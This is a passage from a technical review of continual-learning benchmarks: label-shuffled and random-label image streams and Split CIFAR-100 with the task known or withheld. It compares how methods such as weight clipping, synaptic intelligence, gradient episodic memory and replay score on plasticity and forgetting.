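On mini-ImageNet, the methods that protect weights again did best, and shrink and perturb stayed level at a lower accuracy. The frozen part of the network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which includes mini-ImageNet, so its features already separated these classes before the stream began. Only the two layers on top could learn or forget anything during the stream, so it tests much less feature learning than the other two streams.

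A learner can also improve without protecting important weights. In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024) cut back any weight that grew beyond a fixed range and otherwise trained as usual. On the EMNIST and mini-ImageNet label streams, performance kept improving with clipping, whereas the other methods against plasticity loss only maintained it. They attribute this to how the methods treat weights: the others pull every weight towards some fixed point, useful or not, while clipping leaves a weight alone until it becomes too large. This fits the idea that there were useful features to keep. But clipping has no record of which weights matter, so a rising curve doesn't show that a learner has a mechanism against forgetting.

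### Does it help when labels come back?

Elsayed and Mahmood suggest that CIFAR-10 caused little loss of plasticity because a larger share of its classes keep their label at each shuffle. Labels also return sooner when there are fewer of them, so the network has less change to adapt to. On average, a class gets a particular label once every ten tasks (25,000 steps) with ten classes, and once every 100 tasks (250,000 steps) with 100 classes.

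They offer this as a hypothesis, and their three streams can't test it, because the images, the networks and the number of examples per class all change along with the number of labels. They cite *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues, 2022), which found that networks trained with ordinary gradient descent on long sequences of recurring data accumulated knowledge despite forgetting. That result is only loosely related, because the images in a label stream recur in every task, while old pairings of image and label rarely do.

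*Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) tested this more closely. It ran the EMNIST label stream for five million steps, or 2,000 tasks, and added a version in which 24 of the 47 classes always kept their labels. Plain gradient descent scored 25.8% when all the labels changed and 73.5% when about half did. Much of the gain is trivial, since the fixed classes need no relearning. But if all classes are equally common, the fixed ones supply only 51% of the images. Even if the network classified all of those correctly, it must have classified at least (73.5 − 51.1) / 48.9 = 46% of the others correctly, compared with 25.8% when all the labels changed. Stable labels thus seem to have helped the network learn the changing ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Some of the difference may instead arise because the changing classes had only 23 possible labels rather than 47.

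Adam scored 11.9% when all labels changed and 44.8% when 24 were fixed, which is less than it would have scored by getting only the fixed classes right. Even classes whose labels never changed suffered. Kastner and colleagues describe one possible cause, which is that Adam's running averages of past gradients can point the wrong way after a change of task. In the search by Elsayed and Mahmood, the best setting for AdamW on EMNIST had the average of gradient directions turned off.

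MNIST has ten classes, like CIFAR-10. In the 2023 version of their paper, Elsayed and Mahmood explain that they moved to EMNIST because label-permuted MNIST was so easy that all methods reached very high accuracy. This fits the recurrence hypothesis, but it could also be because digits are easy to recognise. Either way, label-permuted MNIST hardly distinguishes between learners.

Later versions of the test have often used CIFAR-10 instead. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) shuffles CIFAR-10 labels between tasks to isolate how class-level relabelling affects plasticity, and *NeuMoSync* does something similar with 5,000 images per task. Elsayed and Mahmood had used the same kind of shuffle to test forgetting, because most of their learners lost no plasticity on it. Class shuffles appear to be a mild disturbance. In *Disentangling the Causes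 of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), networks of up to 12 layers did better than shallower ones when the classes swapped labels, even though the learning rate suited a depth of four. When each image got its own random label, extra depth sped up the loss of plasticity.

### Old answers in the output layer

A flat curve doesn't prove that the network has lost its features, because the output layer also has to change after every shuffle and may do so badly. On the full EMNIST shuffle, Ramesh and colleagues found that weight decay on all layers raised plain gradient descent from 25.8% to 33.5%, while decay on the output layer alone, about 2.5% of the network's parameters, raised it to 80.1%.

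At each step, decay at rate λ multiplies a weight by 1 − λ before the new update is added, so (1 − λ)^2500 of the old weight remains after a task of 2,500 steps. The following table lists this fraction beside the reported accuracies.

| Decay per step, λ | Old weight left after one task | Online accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost none | 69.4% |
| 0.001 | 8% | 80.1% |
| 0.0001 | 78% | 77.9% |
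| 0.00001 | 98% | 53.1% |

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that decay clears out stale links between features and labels. The best decay rate fits this explanation, since it erases most of the old labelling within one task. The third row fits less well, because a network that still has 78% of its old output weights at the end of a task does almost as well. Slow decay also stops the output weights from growing over hundreds of tasks, which may be the more important effect. Clipping also limits growth, and it reached 61.2% on the same stream.

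They also built a method called FADE, which adjusts the decay rate of each output weight during training according to the errors that follow. It scored 80.7%, barely better than the best fixed rate, but it was much less sensitive to a bad starting value. Starting from the lowest rate in the table, it reached 75.0% instead of 53.1%.

Here a learner did much better by forgetting faster in one layer, so it is risky to read a low score on a label stream as evidence that the hidden layers have lost their features. The result doesn't rule out damage to those layers, though. When the labels change, large output weights send large error signals back through the network, and these could damage features that a smaller output layer would have left intact. Decay on the output layer may have protected the features as well as helped the layer forget the old labels, and online accuracy can't separate the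 two effects.

### Forgetting without an old task

None of these scores comes from retesting the network on an old task, which is an obvious objection to calling them measures of forgetting. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) introduced windowed forgetting as the largest fall in accuracy on fixed test sets within a window of consecutive evaluations, so a network that loses an old task scores badly. Elsayed and Mahmood replaced the test sets with the stream itself, which contains only new tasks. They ran one offline check on EMNIST, using 250 held-out images after each task, but gave those images the labels of the task that had just ended.

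Elsayed and Mahmood reply in their 2023 version. They apply the word forgetting to features instead of tasks, and they prefer measures based on relearning, because testing retention means stopping the learner and a stream never stops. On this view, forgetting matters only if the network later has to relearn what it lost, which lowers its accuracy on future examples. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) takes a similar position on a stream of 1,000 pixel-shuffled tasks. It uses mean accuracy on the last five tasks, which it treats as more informative about loss of plasticity than backward transfer.

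The reply is stronger for shuffled labels than it would be elsewhere. Chance accuracy on an old labelling is normal there, so an ordinary retention test would give the same score to a learner with excellent features and one with none. But the reply only justifies measuring online accuracy. It doesn't show that a learner with a flat curve has lost its features, and finding that out requires examining the features.

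Linear probes at intervals along the stream would do this by showing whether accuracy on held-out images rises or falls. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports such a check on a network trained on a sequence of tasks. The network's accuracy on the first task had fallen from 54.8% to zero. Training a new output layer with the rest of the network frozen brought it back to 41.5%, about three quarters of the original figure, so the collapse at the output was far larger than the loss in the features. A probe on the first layer alone reached 66.9%, more than the whole network had scored when it first learned the task. A newly trained output layer can therefore get more out of a set of features than the original one did, so the three-quarters figure is not simply the share of the features that survived.

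## Random labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10: a memorisation test with a similar name

Many papers on plasticity use random-label MNIST, in which each image gets a random label regardless of its class. Two pictures of a 7 may have the labels 2 and 9, so the network can only memorise the label of each image. The name resembles "label-permuted MNIST", and papers describe both tests as reassigning labels between tasks, but the two require different abilities.

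### Three ways to reassign labels

The table shows three images under three designs, with invented labels.

| | A picture of a 0 | Another 0 | A picture of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class permutation, task A | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Class permutation, task B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Fresh random labels, task A | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Fresh random labels, task B | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Permuted random labels, task A | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Permuted random labels, task B | 6 | 1 | 6 |

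Under class permutation, the two 0s share a label in both tasks, so an ideal network only has to reorder its output rows.

With fresh random labels, the first 0 and the 1 share a label in task A but not in task B, so what the network learned about which images go together doesn't help in the next task. The network may still reuse features that tell individual images apart, provided the images stay the same.

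With permuted random labels, the experimenter draws a random label for each image once and afterwards only shuffles the ten labels. The first 0 and the 1 therefore still share a label in task B. A network that memorised the ten arbitrary groups in task A can fit task B by reordering its output rows, as it could under class permutation.

The designs also differ in how much there is to learn. Specifying one of the 10! permutations takes log₂(3,628,800) ≈ 22 bits, while specifying an arbitrary labelling of 1,200 images takes 1,200 × log₂ 10 ≈ 3,990 bits. The network must learn the larger amount in every task if each task has fresh random labels, but only in the first task if later tasks permute the same random labels.

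### Can the old features solve a new random labelling?

Kastner and colleagues describe a test that fixes 2,048 images, gives each one a label drawn uniformly from ten, and randomly reassigns the labels in each later task. They write that a network can solve random-label tasks exactly by keeping its features and learning a permutation of the final layer. This is true if each later task permutes the ten labels, but false if it draws a new label for every image, which is the natural reading of their description.

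Reordering the output layer can't work, because it gives every image in an old group the same new label. Each old group has about 205 images, and their new labels are spread almost evenly over the ten classes. Even if each group got the most common new label among its images, only about 13% of the answers would be right.

A more generous version of the claim allows the final layer to be relearned from scratch. The network has 256 hidden units, so the output layer has 257 parameters per label, including a constant. These can fit any labelling of 257 images if the images' features, with the constant included, are linearly independent, but the test has 2,048 images. By Radon's theorem, any 258 points in a space of 256 dimensions can be split into two groups that no flat boundary separates, so there are some labellings the layer cannot fit, whatever the features are. Whether it can fit a typical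 random labelling of 2,048 images depends on the features.

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* runs its random-label CIFAR-10 test on all 50,000 training images with a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network whose last layer receives 512 features. That layer has 10 × 513 = 5,130 parameters, or 164,160 bits at 32 bits each. An arbitrary list of 50,000 labels takes about 166,100 bits to specify, so with the old features frozen, even the best possible last layer could not fit every label in almost any such task.

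Something useful does seem to carry over between random-label tasks, though. Kastner and colleagues found that a network with weights reset at intervals lost very little plasticity, but did worse than networks that kept their weights on random-label CIFAR-10, which was too hard to solve within one task.

*NeuMoSync* measures the head start directly, by giving a trained network and a fresh copy the same short training on a new random-label CIFAR-10 task. The trained network was ahead with all five methods compared, by 0.8 to 8.1 percentage points. Remembering the old labels can't explain this, since the new ones are unrelated to them. The paper suggests that its own method, which had the largest lead, had learned a general strategy for memorising.

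### Why these tests report training accuracy

A random label gives no information about the label of any other image, so every network averages about 10% accuracy on images outside the training set, however well it has learned the task. For this reason, *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) reports training accuracy on random-label CIFAR-10. It reports accuracy on held-out images for shuffled pixels and class-permuted CIFAR-100, where a network can generalise to new images.

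A random-label test measures whether a network can still fit new training data, but a network can keep that ability while its accuracy falls on images it hasn't seen. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* reports this on class-permuted CIFAR-10. A deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear steps between them, kept its training accuracy over the tasks while its test accuracy declined, which a random-label test would not have detected.

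The settings vary so much that scores from different papers are hardly comparable, even on MNIST:

| | Images | Passes through the data per task | Weight updates per task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Linearity Injection* | 1,200 | 200 | 15,000 | 250 |
| *NeuMoSync* | 1,200 | 200 | 15,000 | 50 |
| Kastner and colleagues | 2,048 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| *Gradually Changing World* | 5,120 | 240 | 2,400 | at least 50 |

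On CIFAR-10, *Adaptive Linearity Injection* uses 700 passes and *NeuMoSync* uses 50, although both use 1,200 images and the same small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units. Rosseau and colleagues use 256 passes and 200 tasks.

Accuracy during training mostly measures how quickly a network starts to learn when each task has only 40 updates, but with 15,000 updates it also measures whether the network can memorise the labels at all. A method that speeds up learning could therefore look excellent in the first setting and ordinary in the second.

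### How far ordinary training declines

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* reports the steepest fall in training accuracy. A network with four layers of 256 units, trained with Adam and no remedy for plasticity loss, memorised its first random-label MNIST tasks perfectly, but after 50 tasks its training accuracy was no better than guessing. Shuffling pixels did much less harm to the same kind of network, which lost about 10 points of test accuracy over 100 tasks on EMNIST.

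The decline doesn't always begin at once. *NeuMoSync* includes a small Vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how to combine them, trained on 100 random-label CIFAR-10 tasks. The paper gives its average accuracy over the last 25, 50, 75 and 100 tasks, from which the average for each quarter follows by subtraction:

| | Tasks 1–25 | Tasks 26–50 | Tasks 51–75 | Tasks 76–100 |
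|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 58% | 76% | 59% | 49% |
| NeuMoSync | 57% | 64% | 69% | 68% |

An experiment with 50 tasks would have shown the transformer improving and ahead of the model it was compared with. Dohare and colleagues had seen the same rise and later fall on ImageNet.

NeuMoSync adds a small controller network to an ordinary classifier. For each input, the controller adjusts the strength of each unit's weights, how much the unit draws on a slowly changing average of past weights, the shape of its response and a constant offset. Performance dropped sharply when the controller was replaced by fixed adjustments that each unit learned for itself.

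### Which remedies hold

Continual backprop, which keeps resetting a few little-used units, and ReDo, which resets inactive ones, both stopped accuracy from falling on the random-label tasks in *NeuMoSync*, but accuracy stayed low. The same methods did far better on class-permuted CIFAR-10. The comparison uses average final accuracy and the same small network throughout.

| | Random-label CIFAR-10 | Class-permuted CIFAR-10 |
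|---|---|---|
| Continual backprop | 38.2% | 90.1% |
| Concatenated ReLU | 35.0% | 89.4% |
| ReDo | 27.1% | 77.4% |
| NeuMoSync | 64.7% | 92.8% |

Continual backprop and NeuMoSync differ by 27 points on random labels but by fewer than 3 on permuted classes. Part of the difference between the columns comes from the training schedule, since the class-permuted tasks have 5,000 images and about 6,250 updates, compared with 1,200 images and 3,750 updates for the random-label tasks. Still, a paper that tested only class permutation would have found little difference between the two methods.

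Standard ReLU passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, so a unit whose input is negative for every image receives no gradient and stops learning. The concatenated ReLU in the table avoids this by passing on the positive and negative parts separately. *Adaptive Linearity Injection* proposes a fix that needs fewer extra parameters. It gives each unit a learnable slope for negative inputs, so that some gradient always gets through, and this adds 200 parameters to the small network used there. Over 250 random-label MNIST tasks, accuracy fell badly with standard ReLU but held up with the learnable slope.

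Kastner et al. and Rosseau et al. both work on the weights instead. A layer's weight matrix stretches some combinations of its inputs and shrinks others, by factors called singular values. On random-label CIFAR-10, Kastner et al. found that the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the last. If the error signal from a new task points along a direction that a layer has shrunk, little of it reaches the earlier layers, so they learn slowly.

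At the end of each task, their remedy, SingularClip, raises any factor below ½ to ½ and lowers any factor above 2 to 2. It beat all six other methods in their comparison on random-label MNIST and CIFAR-10. Limiting only the large factors also helped a good deal, but less than limiting both large and small ones. Rosseau and colleagues instead apply a constant pull towards 1 to all the factors, in a variant of Adam called AdamO. Their methods did better than the alternatives on random-label CIFAR-10 over 200 tasks. The margin was narrower on class-permuted CIFAR-100 over 1,000 tasks, which they attribute to scores already being close to the maximum.

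Under class permutation, a remedy's effect also depends on where in the network it acts. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, added units to networks during training and then permuted the classes of CIFAR-100. Networks that had grown only near the output adapted fastest, while those that had grown throughout ended at a lower accuracy. This is expected, since a class permutation requires no new features.

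### Does the sudden switch cause the decline?

All these tests replace every label at once. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* tests how much of the damage comes from the sudden change by replacing each switch with 50 small steps. For random labels, these steps change the target probabilities. If an image's label goes from 3 to 7, the target starts at 100% for label 3. A quarter of the way through, it is 55% for label 3 and 5% for each of the others, and halfway it is 10% for every label. In the second half, the target moves in the same way from 10% for every label to 100% for label 7.

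This largely prevented the collapse on random-label MNIST. The network lost a little accuracy after task 35 but still did better than with any of the four established remedies tested, which included weight penalties and resetting inactive units. Smaller steps worked better. Accuracy dropped markedly after about 20 tasks with sudden switches, stayed close to perfect with 50 steps per switch, and was in between with a single stop at the halfway point.

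At the halfway point the target is the same for every image, so training there erases the old labels before the network learns the new ones. Adding this single intermediate step already helped, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from clearing old labels, much as decay on the output layer did in the experiments of Ramesh and colleagues. Finer steps helped more, so clearing old labels isn't the whole explanation.

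The paper also gives a proof that gradual change preserves plasticity. The proof treats each small change as a slight stretching of the loss surface, which plots the error for every possible setting of the weights. The bottom of the valley then moves only a little, and gradient descent can follow it. But stretching the surface leaves its valleys as deep as before, so the proof assumes that an equally good solution to the new task always lies close to the old one. It is unclear whether this holds for a fresh set of random labels.

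The experiments better support the paper's view that sudden switches exaggerate the loss of plasticity, but such switches don't cause a collapse in every network. With a penalty on large weights, a ResNet-18 kept nearly perfect training accuracy on random-label CIFAR-10 despite abrupt switches. On MNIST, the smaller network's accuracy fell as fast with the same type of penalty as without it. The paper suggests that the penalty may not have helped there because of inactive units and the lack of skip connections, which let signals bypass layers.

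## Split CIFAR-100 with the task known: the 2017 experiments

Each task in Split CIFAR-100 brings new classes and the labels stay fixed, whereas label-permuted MNIST reuses the same images with different labels. The CIFAR-100 tasks therefore don't contradict each other, so one network could in principle solve them all, and the features it learns on one group of classes may help with the next. In the two 2017 experiments that set the pattern for later work, the network is told which task a test image belongs to and only has to choose among that task's classes.

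### CIFAR-10 first, then half of CIFAR-100

In *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) trained a network first on all of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and then on five more tasks of ten consecutive CIFAR-100 classes each, so the sequence used only half of CIFAR-100. The network had four convolutional layers and one dense layer, shared across tasks, and a separate output head for each task. It trained for 60 epochs on each task in batches of 256. This took about 11,700 weight updates on CIFAR-10 but about 1,200 on each later task, because CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500.

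Their method, synaptic intelligence, penalises changes to weights that did a lot to lower the loss on earlier tasks. In each update, the change in the loss is roughly the sum, over all weights, of the gradient times the distance the weight moved, so each weight has its own share. At the end of a task, the method divides a weight's total share by the square of the distance it moved over the whole task (plus a small constant). It adds the result to Ω, the weight's importance from earlier tasks. On the next task, the network then minimises

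loss on the new task + c × the sum of Ω (w − w_old)² over all weights

where w_old is the weight's value at the end of the previous task and c sets the strength of the protection. Suppose a weight moved by 0.5 and accounted for 0.2 of the drop in loss. Its importance is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. With c = 1, moving it all the way back would cost 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which is exactly what it had gained.

Zenke and colleagues compared three ways of training the same network: in sequence with the penalty, in sequence without it, and from scratch on each task alone. They repeated every run five times. After the last task:

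- Without the penalty, accuracy was lower the older the task.
- With the penalty, accuracy was similar across all six tasks. It was higher than without the penalty on every task except the last.
- The network with the penalty matched or beat training from scratch on every task except the first.

The networks trained from scratch did better on their training images but no better on new ones, which suggests overfitting. This is unsurprising for a network with over a million weights trained on 5,000 images.

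The value of c was chosen by running the whole task sequence with several values. A learner that meets each task only once couldn't do this, so the result somewhat overstates how well the method would work in use.

### A network that forgets can still beat a fresh one

It is tempting to read the third result as showing that the network with the penalty forgot almost nothing. But a network that has already trained on CIFAR-10 starts each later task with useful features, and a fresh network has to learn them from 5,000 images. The earlier tasks act as pretraining. The lead over a fresh network on any task therefore has two parts:

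final accuracy − fresh accuracy = (accuracy just after learning − fresh accuracy) + (final accuracy − accuracy just after learning)

The first bracket is transfer from earlier tasks, and the second is the change in accuracy since the task was learned, which is negative if the network forgot. If a fresh network gets 60% on a task, and the sequential network gets 72% just after learning it and 65% at the end, the sequential network ends 5 points ahead of the fresh one even though it has forgotten 7.

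Final accuracies separate transfer from forgetting only on the first and last tasks. The network has had no time to forget the last task, so any lead over a fresh network there is transfer. The network without the penalty did at least as well on that task as the network with it, which at least matched the fresh one, so any gain from earlier training did not depend on the penalty. On the first task there was nothing to transfer from, so the shortfall against a fresh network must be forgetting.

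The penalty may help with learning as well as retention. Zenke and colleagues also split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes. After training on the first task, a network with the penalty scored about 4.5 points higher on the second than one without it. They suggest that the penalty improves transfer, probably by keeping the network from overfitting. In the six-task sequence, this benefit had disappeared by the last task, possibly because Ω only grows, so each new task leaves the weights less free to move.

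von Oswald, Henning and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Learning with Hypernetworks*, repeated the experiment with the same network and also tested each task just after training on it. In their method, a second network generates the classifier's weights from a short code for each task, and a penalty keeps the weights it generates for old codes from changing. Their method averaged 74.75% just after each task and 71.29% at the end, so it lost about 3.5 points. They give 73.85% as the final average for synaptic intelligence. They also say that their network's initial performance was slightly worse, so some of the 2.6-point gap may have nothing to do with forgetting.

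Pan and colleagues object to penalties on weights in general, because quite different weights can give the same answers and staying close to the old weights doesn't guarantee the old answers. Their method instead holds the network's outputs steady on a few stored images. *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference* (2023) presents a later method that also works on outputs. It came close to or beat both separate training and joint training on every task except the first. Joint training doesn't seem to be a ceiling on this benchmark, though it usually serves as the upper reference. One reason may be that CIFAR-10 supplies two thirds of the images in the joint data.

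Transfer also depends on the order of the tasks. In *Sequence Transferability and Task Order Selection in Continual Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the same learners on different random task sequences. Average accuracy correlated well with a measure of how easily the network could transfer from each task to the next. It also correlated with a measure of how easily the final network could transfer back to the old tasks, which is closer to retention. Both measures come from the trained networks, so the correlations don't establish that transfer caused the higher scores.

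### Twenty tasks, each image seen once

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato wanted a setting closer to human learning, with many small tasks and a single pass through the data. They divided the 100 classes into 20 tasks of five classes and 2,500 images each, so guessing scores 20%. They trained a smaller version of ResNet-18 in batches of ten images, which gives 250 updates per task.

Gradient episodic memory keeps the last few images of each task. Before every update, it computes the gradient on the new images and one gradient for each old task on its stored images. If the new gradient has a negative dot product with any old one, the method replaces the new gradient with the closest vector whose dot product with every old gradient is zero or positive. For example, if the new gradient is (1, −1) and an old task's gradient is (0, 1), their dot product is −1 and the closest permitted vector is (1, 0). The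 method still allows updates that lower the error on old tasks, so the network can improve on them.

The table gives their results in percent. They averaged the change over all 20 tasks, so the first column equals the last column minus the middle one.

| Learner | Just after learning | Change by the end | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate small network for each task | 42.4 | none | 42.4 |
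| One plain network | 58.6 | −12.3 | 46.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 57.8 | −8.0 | 49.8 |
| iCaRL | 62.9 | −8.3 | 54.6 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 67.4 | +0.4 | 67.8 |

(iCaRL also stores old images, and it classifies a new image by comparing it with them.)

Gradient episodic memory finished 21.5 points ahead of the plain network. About 12.7 of those points came from better retention and 8.8 from learning the tasks better initially. Elastic weight consolidation gained only through better retention, and it learned new tasks slightly less well than the plain network.

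The method's accuracy depends heavily on how many training images it stores. With 5,120, about a tenth of the training set, it did far better than the other methods. With 200, or two per class, it reached 48.7%, about the same as elastic weight consolidation. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report two scores for 5,120 images, 65.4% in the comparison of memory sizes and 67.8% in the full results, so gaps of two or three points in this setting mean little.

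Their full accuracy matrices also show how much the earlier tasks acted as pretraining. Here are averages for elastic weight consolidation over the first and last five tasks, with the separate small networks for comparison:

| | Tasks 1–5 | Tasks 16–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation, just after learning | 43% | 67% |
| Elastic weight consolidation, at the end | 35% | 60% |
| Separate small networks | 42% | 41% |

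At the end, the network scored 25 points lower on the oldest tasks than on the newest. Only 1 point of that gap came from forgetting, since the network lost 9 points on the oldest tasks and 8 on the newest. The other 24 points were already there when it had just learned each task. The separate networks scored the same on both groups, so the later tasks weren't easier, and the shared network had become better at learning CIFAR-100 classes.

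The same caution also applies to the first result of Zenke and colleagues. Some of the decline with task age in their plain network could arise because older tasks had less earlier training to build on, although CIFAR-10 had already given all the later tasks a good head start. Comparing the same task with and without the penalty avoids the problem, because both networks are trained on the same classes after the same amount of earlier training.

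### One name, many set-ups

The two experiments differ in almost everything except the images, and later papers use the name Split CIFAR-100 for other versions. *CODE-CL* (Apolinario, Choudhary and Roy, 2024) uses ten tasks of ten classes, with the task known. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) and *Encoders and Ensembles for Task-Free Continual Learning* (Shanahan, Kaplanis and Mitrović, 2021) do not tell the network which task an image belongs to, so it has to choose among all 100 classes.

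| | Tasks | Passes per task | Stored images | Network | Guessing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenke and colleagues | CIFAR-10, then 5 of 10 consecutive classes | 60 | none | Small convolutional network | 10% | 73.9% |
| von Oswald and colleagues | The same | 200 | none | ResNet-32 | 10% | about 82% |
| Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | 20 of 5 classes | 1 | 5,120 | Reduced ResNet-18 | 20% | 67.8% |
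| Apolinario and colleagues | 10 of 10 classes | up to 200 | none | 5-layer AlexNet | 10% | 77.2% |
| Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues | 20 of 5 classes, random order | 1, with 3 updates per batch | 2,000 | Slim ResNet-18 | 1% | 28.2% (plain replay) |
| Shanahan and colleagues | 20 of 5 similar classes | 1 | none | Frozen ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 1% | 55.3% |

The score can change more with the set-up than with the method. On the same sequence of tasks, hypernetworks reached 71.3% with the small network and about 82% with ResNet-32 and longer training. Elastic weight consolidation scored 49.8% in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment and 68.8% in the comparison by Apolinario and colleagues. A-GEM, a variant of gradient episodic memory that needs less computation, scored 64.0% in that comparison and 3.1% in the one by Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues.

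The settings in each column of the table affect what the test measures. Choosing among five classes is easier than choosing among ten. Five similar classes, such as CIFAR-100's group of beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales, are harder to tell apart than five dissimilar ones. A network pretrained on ImageNet has most of the features it needs before the first task, so it has less to learn or forget.

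More passes over the data can help one learner and hurt another. On 20 tasks of rotated MNIST digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found that going from one pass to five lowered the plain network's average accuracy from 53% to 43%, because it forgot much more, but raised elastic weight consolidation's from 55% to 61%. The gap between the two grew from 2 points to 18.

Shanahan and colleagues quote an earlier warning that "comparing reported results in continual learning requires great diligence". Comparing each result with a joint-training score from the same set-up helps a little. Apolinario and colleagues report 79.6%, which is 2.4 points below their joint-training score. In the study by Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues, plain replay scores 7.1 points below a network that saw the same data in shuffled order.

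Average accuracy still mixes retention with transfer even when one paper runs every method in the same set-up. Apolinario and colleagues compare their method, CODE-CL, with gradient projection memory, which blocks weight updates in directions that mattered for old tasks. Gradient projection memory forgot almost nothing, with a backward transfer of −0.2, and averaged 72.1%. CODE-CL relaxes this restriction so that new tasks can reuse what they share with old ones. It forgot slightly more, with a backward transfer of −1.1, but its average accuracy was five points higher because it learned each task better.

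## Split CIFAR-100 with the task withheld

In the 2017 experiments, the network received the task label with each test image, so it only had to choose among five or ten classes. People who use a classifier usually can't supply that label. Without it, the network has to choose among all 100 classes, and the accuracy of some well-known methods drops from about 75% to 8% on the same sequence of tasks.

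### Three questions about one photograph

In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018) sorted continual learning tests into three types by what changes between tasks and whether the network is given the task identity. Van de Ven and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same types, and many papers now use their terms: task-incremental, domain-incremental and class-incremental learning.

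Take a CIFAR-100 photograph of a beaver, and suppose that the first of ten tasks contained beavers, tulips and eight other classes. The three tests ask different questions about it:

- Task-incremental: "This image belongs to task 1. Is it a beaver, a tulip or one of the other eight classes in that task?" Guessing scores 10%.
- Domain-incremental: "Is this the first, second, third or a later class of its task?" All tasks share ten outputs, and the network doesn't know the task. Guessing again scores 10%.
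- Class-incremental: "Which of the 100 classes is it?" Guessing scores 1%.

The domain-incremental question makes sense if each shared answer means the same thing in every task. van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a network that first learns cats and chickens and then dogs and ducks, where the question can be "Is it a mammal or a bird?" In a random split of CIFAR-100, the first output might stand for beavers in one task and skyscrapers in another. Some papers nevertheless use the split this way, including *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026). That paper's scores aren't comparable with task-incremental or class-incremental scores.

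Hsu and colleagues ran all three tests on MNIST, with five tasks of two digits each. Elastic weight consolidation scored 97.7% on the task-incremental test, 58.9% on the domain-incremental test and 19.8% on the class-incremental test. Replay, which mixes stored old images into the training data, scored 99.4%, 95.2% and 90.8% with about 1,100 images stored. The task-incremental test barely distinguished the two methods from each other or from a plain network, which reached 98.1% once Hsu and colleagues replaced Adam with Adagrad, another standard training algorithm.

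### The same tasks, scored each way

van de Ven and colleagues did the same with CIFAR-100, using ten random tasks of ten classes. They pretrained the convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and froze them, so only the top of the network could learn or forget. The table gives average accuracy in percent after the last task.

| Learner | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
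| Plain network | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Learning without forgetting | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

(Learning without forgetting stores no images. It trains the network to keep giving its old answers to the new images.)

Joint training has nothing to forget, but it still loses 29 points between the first column, where the network knows the task, and the last, where it has to choose among all 100 classes. That much of the drop comes from the harder problem. Elastic weight consolidation loses 68 points, falling from 2.4 points behind joint training to 41.6 behind. The order of the methods also changes, with learning without forgetting 2 points ahead of replay in the first column and 12 points behind it in the last.

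Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning*, report backward transfer as well as accuracy, for a ResNet-18 on ten tasks of ten classes. Their replay method stores 500 images, five per class at the end. They don't list learning accuracy, but it follows from the identity between the three measures (average accuracy = learning accuracy + 0.9 × backward transfer, for ten tasks):

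| Learner | Task at test time | Just after learning (calculated) | Change by the end | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | known | 90.0 | −62.5 | 33.8 |
| Plain network | withheld | 90.0 | −89.7 | 9.3 |
| Replay | known | 88.5 | −16.8 | 73.4 |
| Replay | withheld | 88.3 | −74.8 | 21.0 |

The calculated column is almost the same whether or not the network is told the task. Just after learning a task, the network therefore gains almost nothing from being told which task that task's images belong to. It must already be assigning nearly all of them to one of the newest classes.

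This makes learning accuracy a poor measure of plasticity in the class-incremental test. It does not penalize a network for always predicting one of the ten newest classes, even though that network never has to distinguish a newly learned class, such as otter, from an earlier one, such as beaver. Joint training, which requires such distinctions, scores only 71.3% across all 100 classes in the same experiments.

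Backward transfer can be negative even when a network has forgotten nothing, because the network chooses among ten classes after the first task and among 100 at the end. Even a network retrained on all the data at every stage would probably fall from around 90% accuracy on the first task to around 71%. But the larger number of classes can't explain a fall of 75 or 90 points.

For the plain network, most of the drop in accuracy remains when the task is known, so it has become bad at telling old classes apart. Replay mostly prevents this. The network trained with replay loses 17 points when the task is known and 75 when it is withheld, so most of its errors on old images are confusions with classes from other tasks.

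Storing more images helps more with these confusions than with other errors. With 2,000 images instead of 500, replay gained 8 points with the task known and 15 with it withheld.

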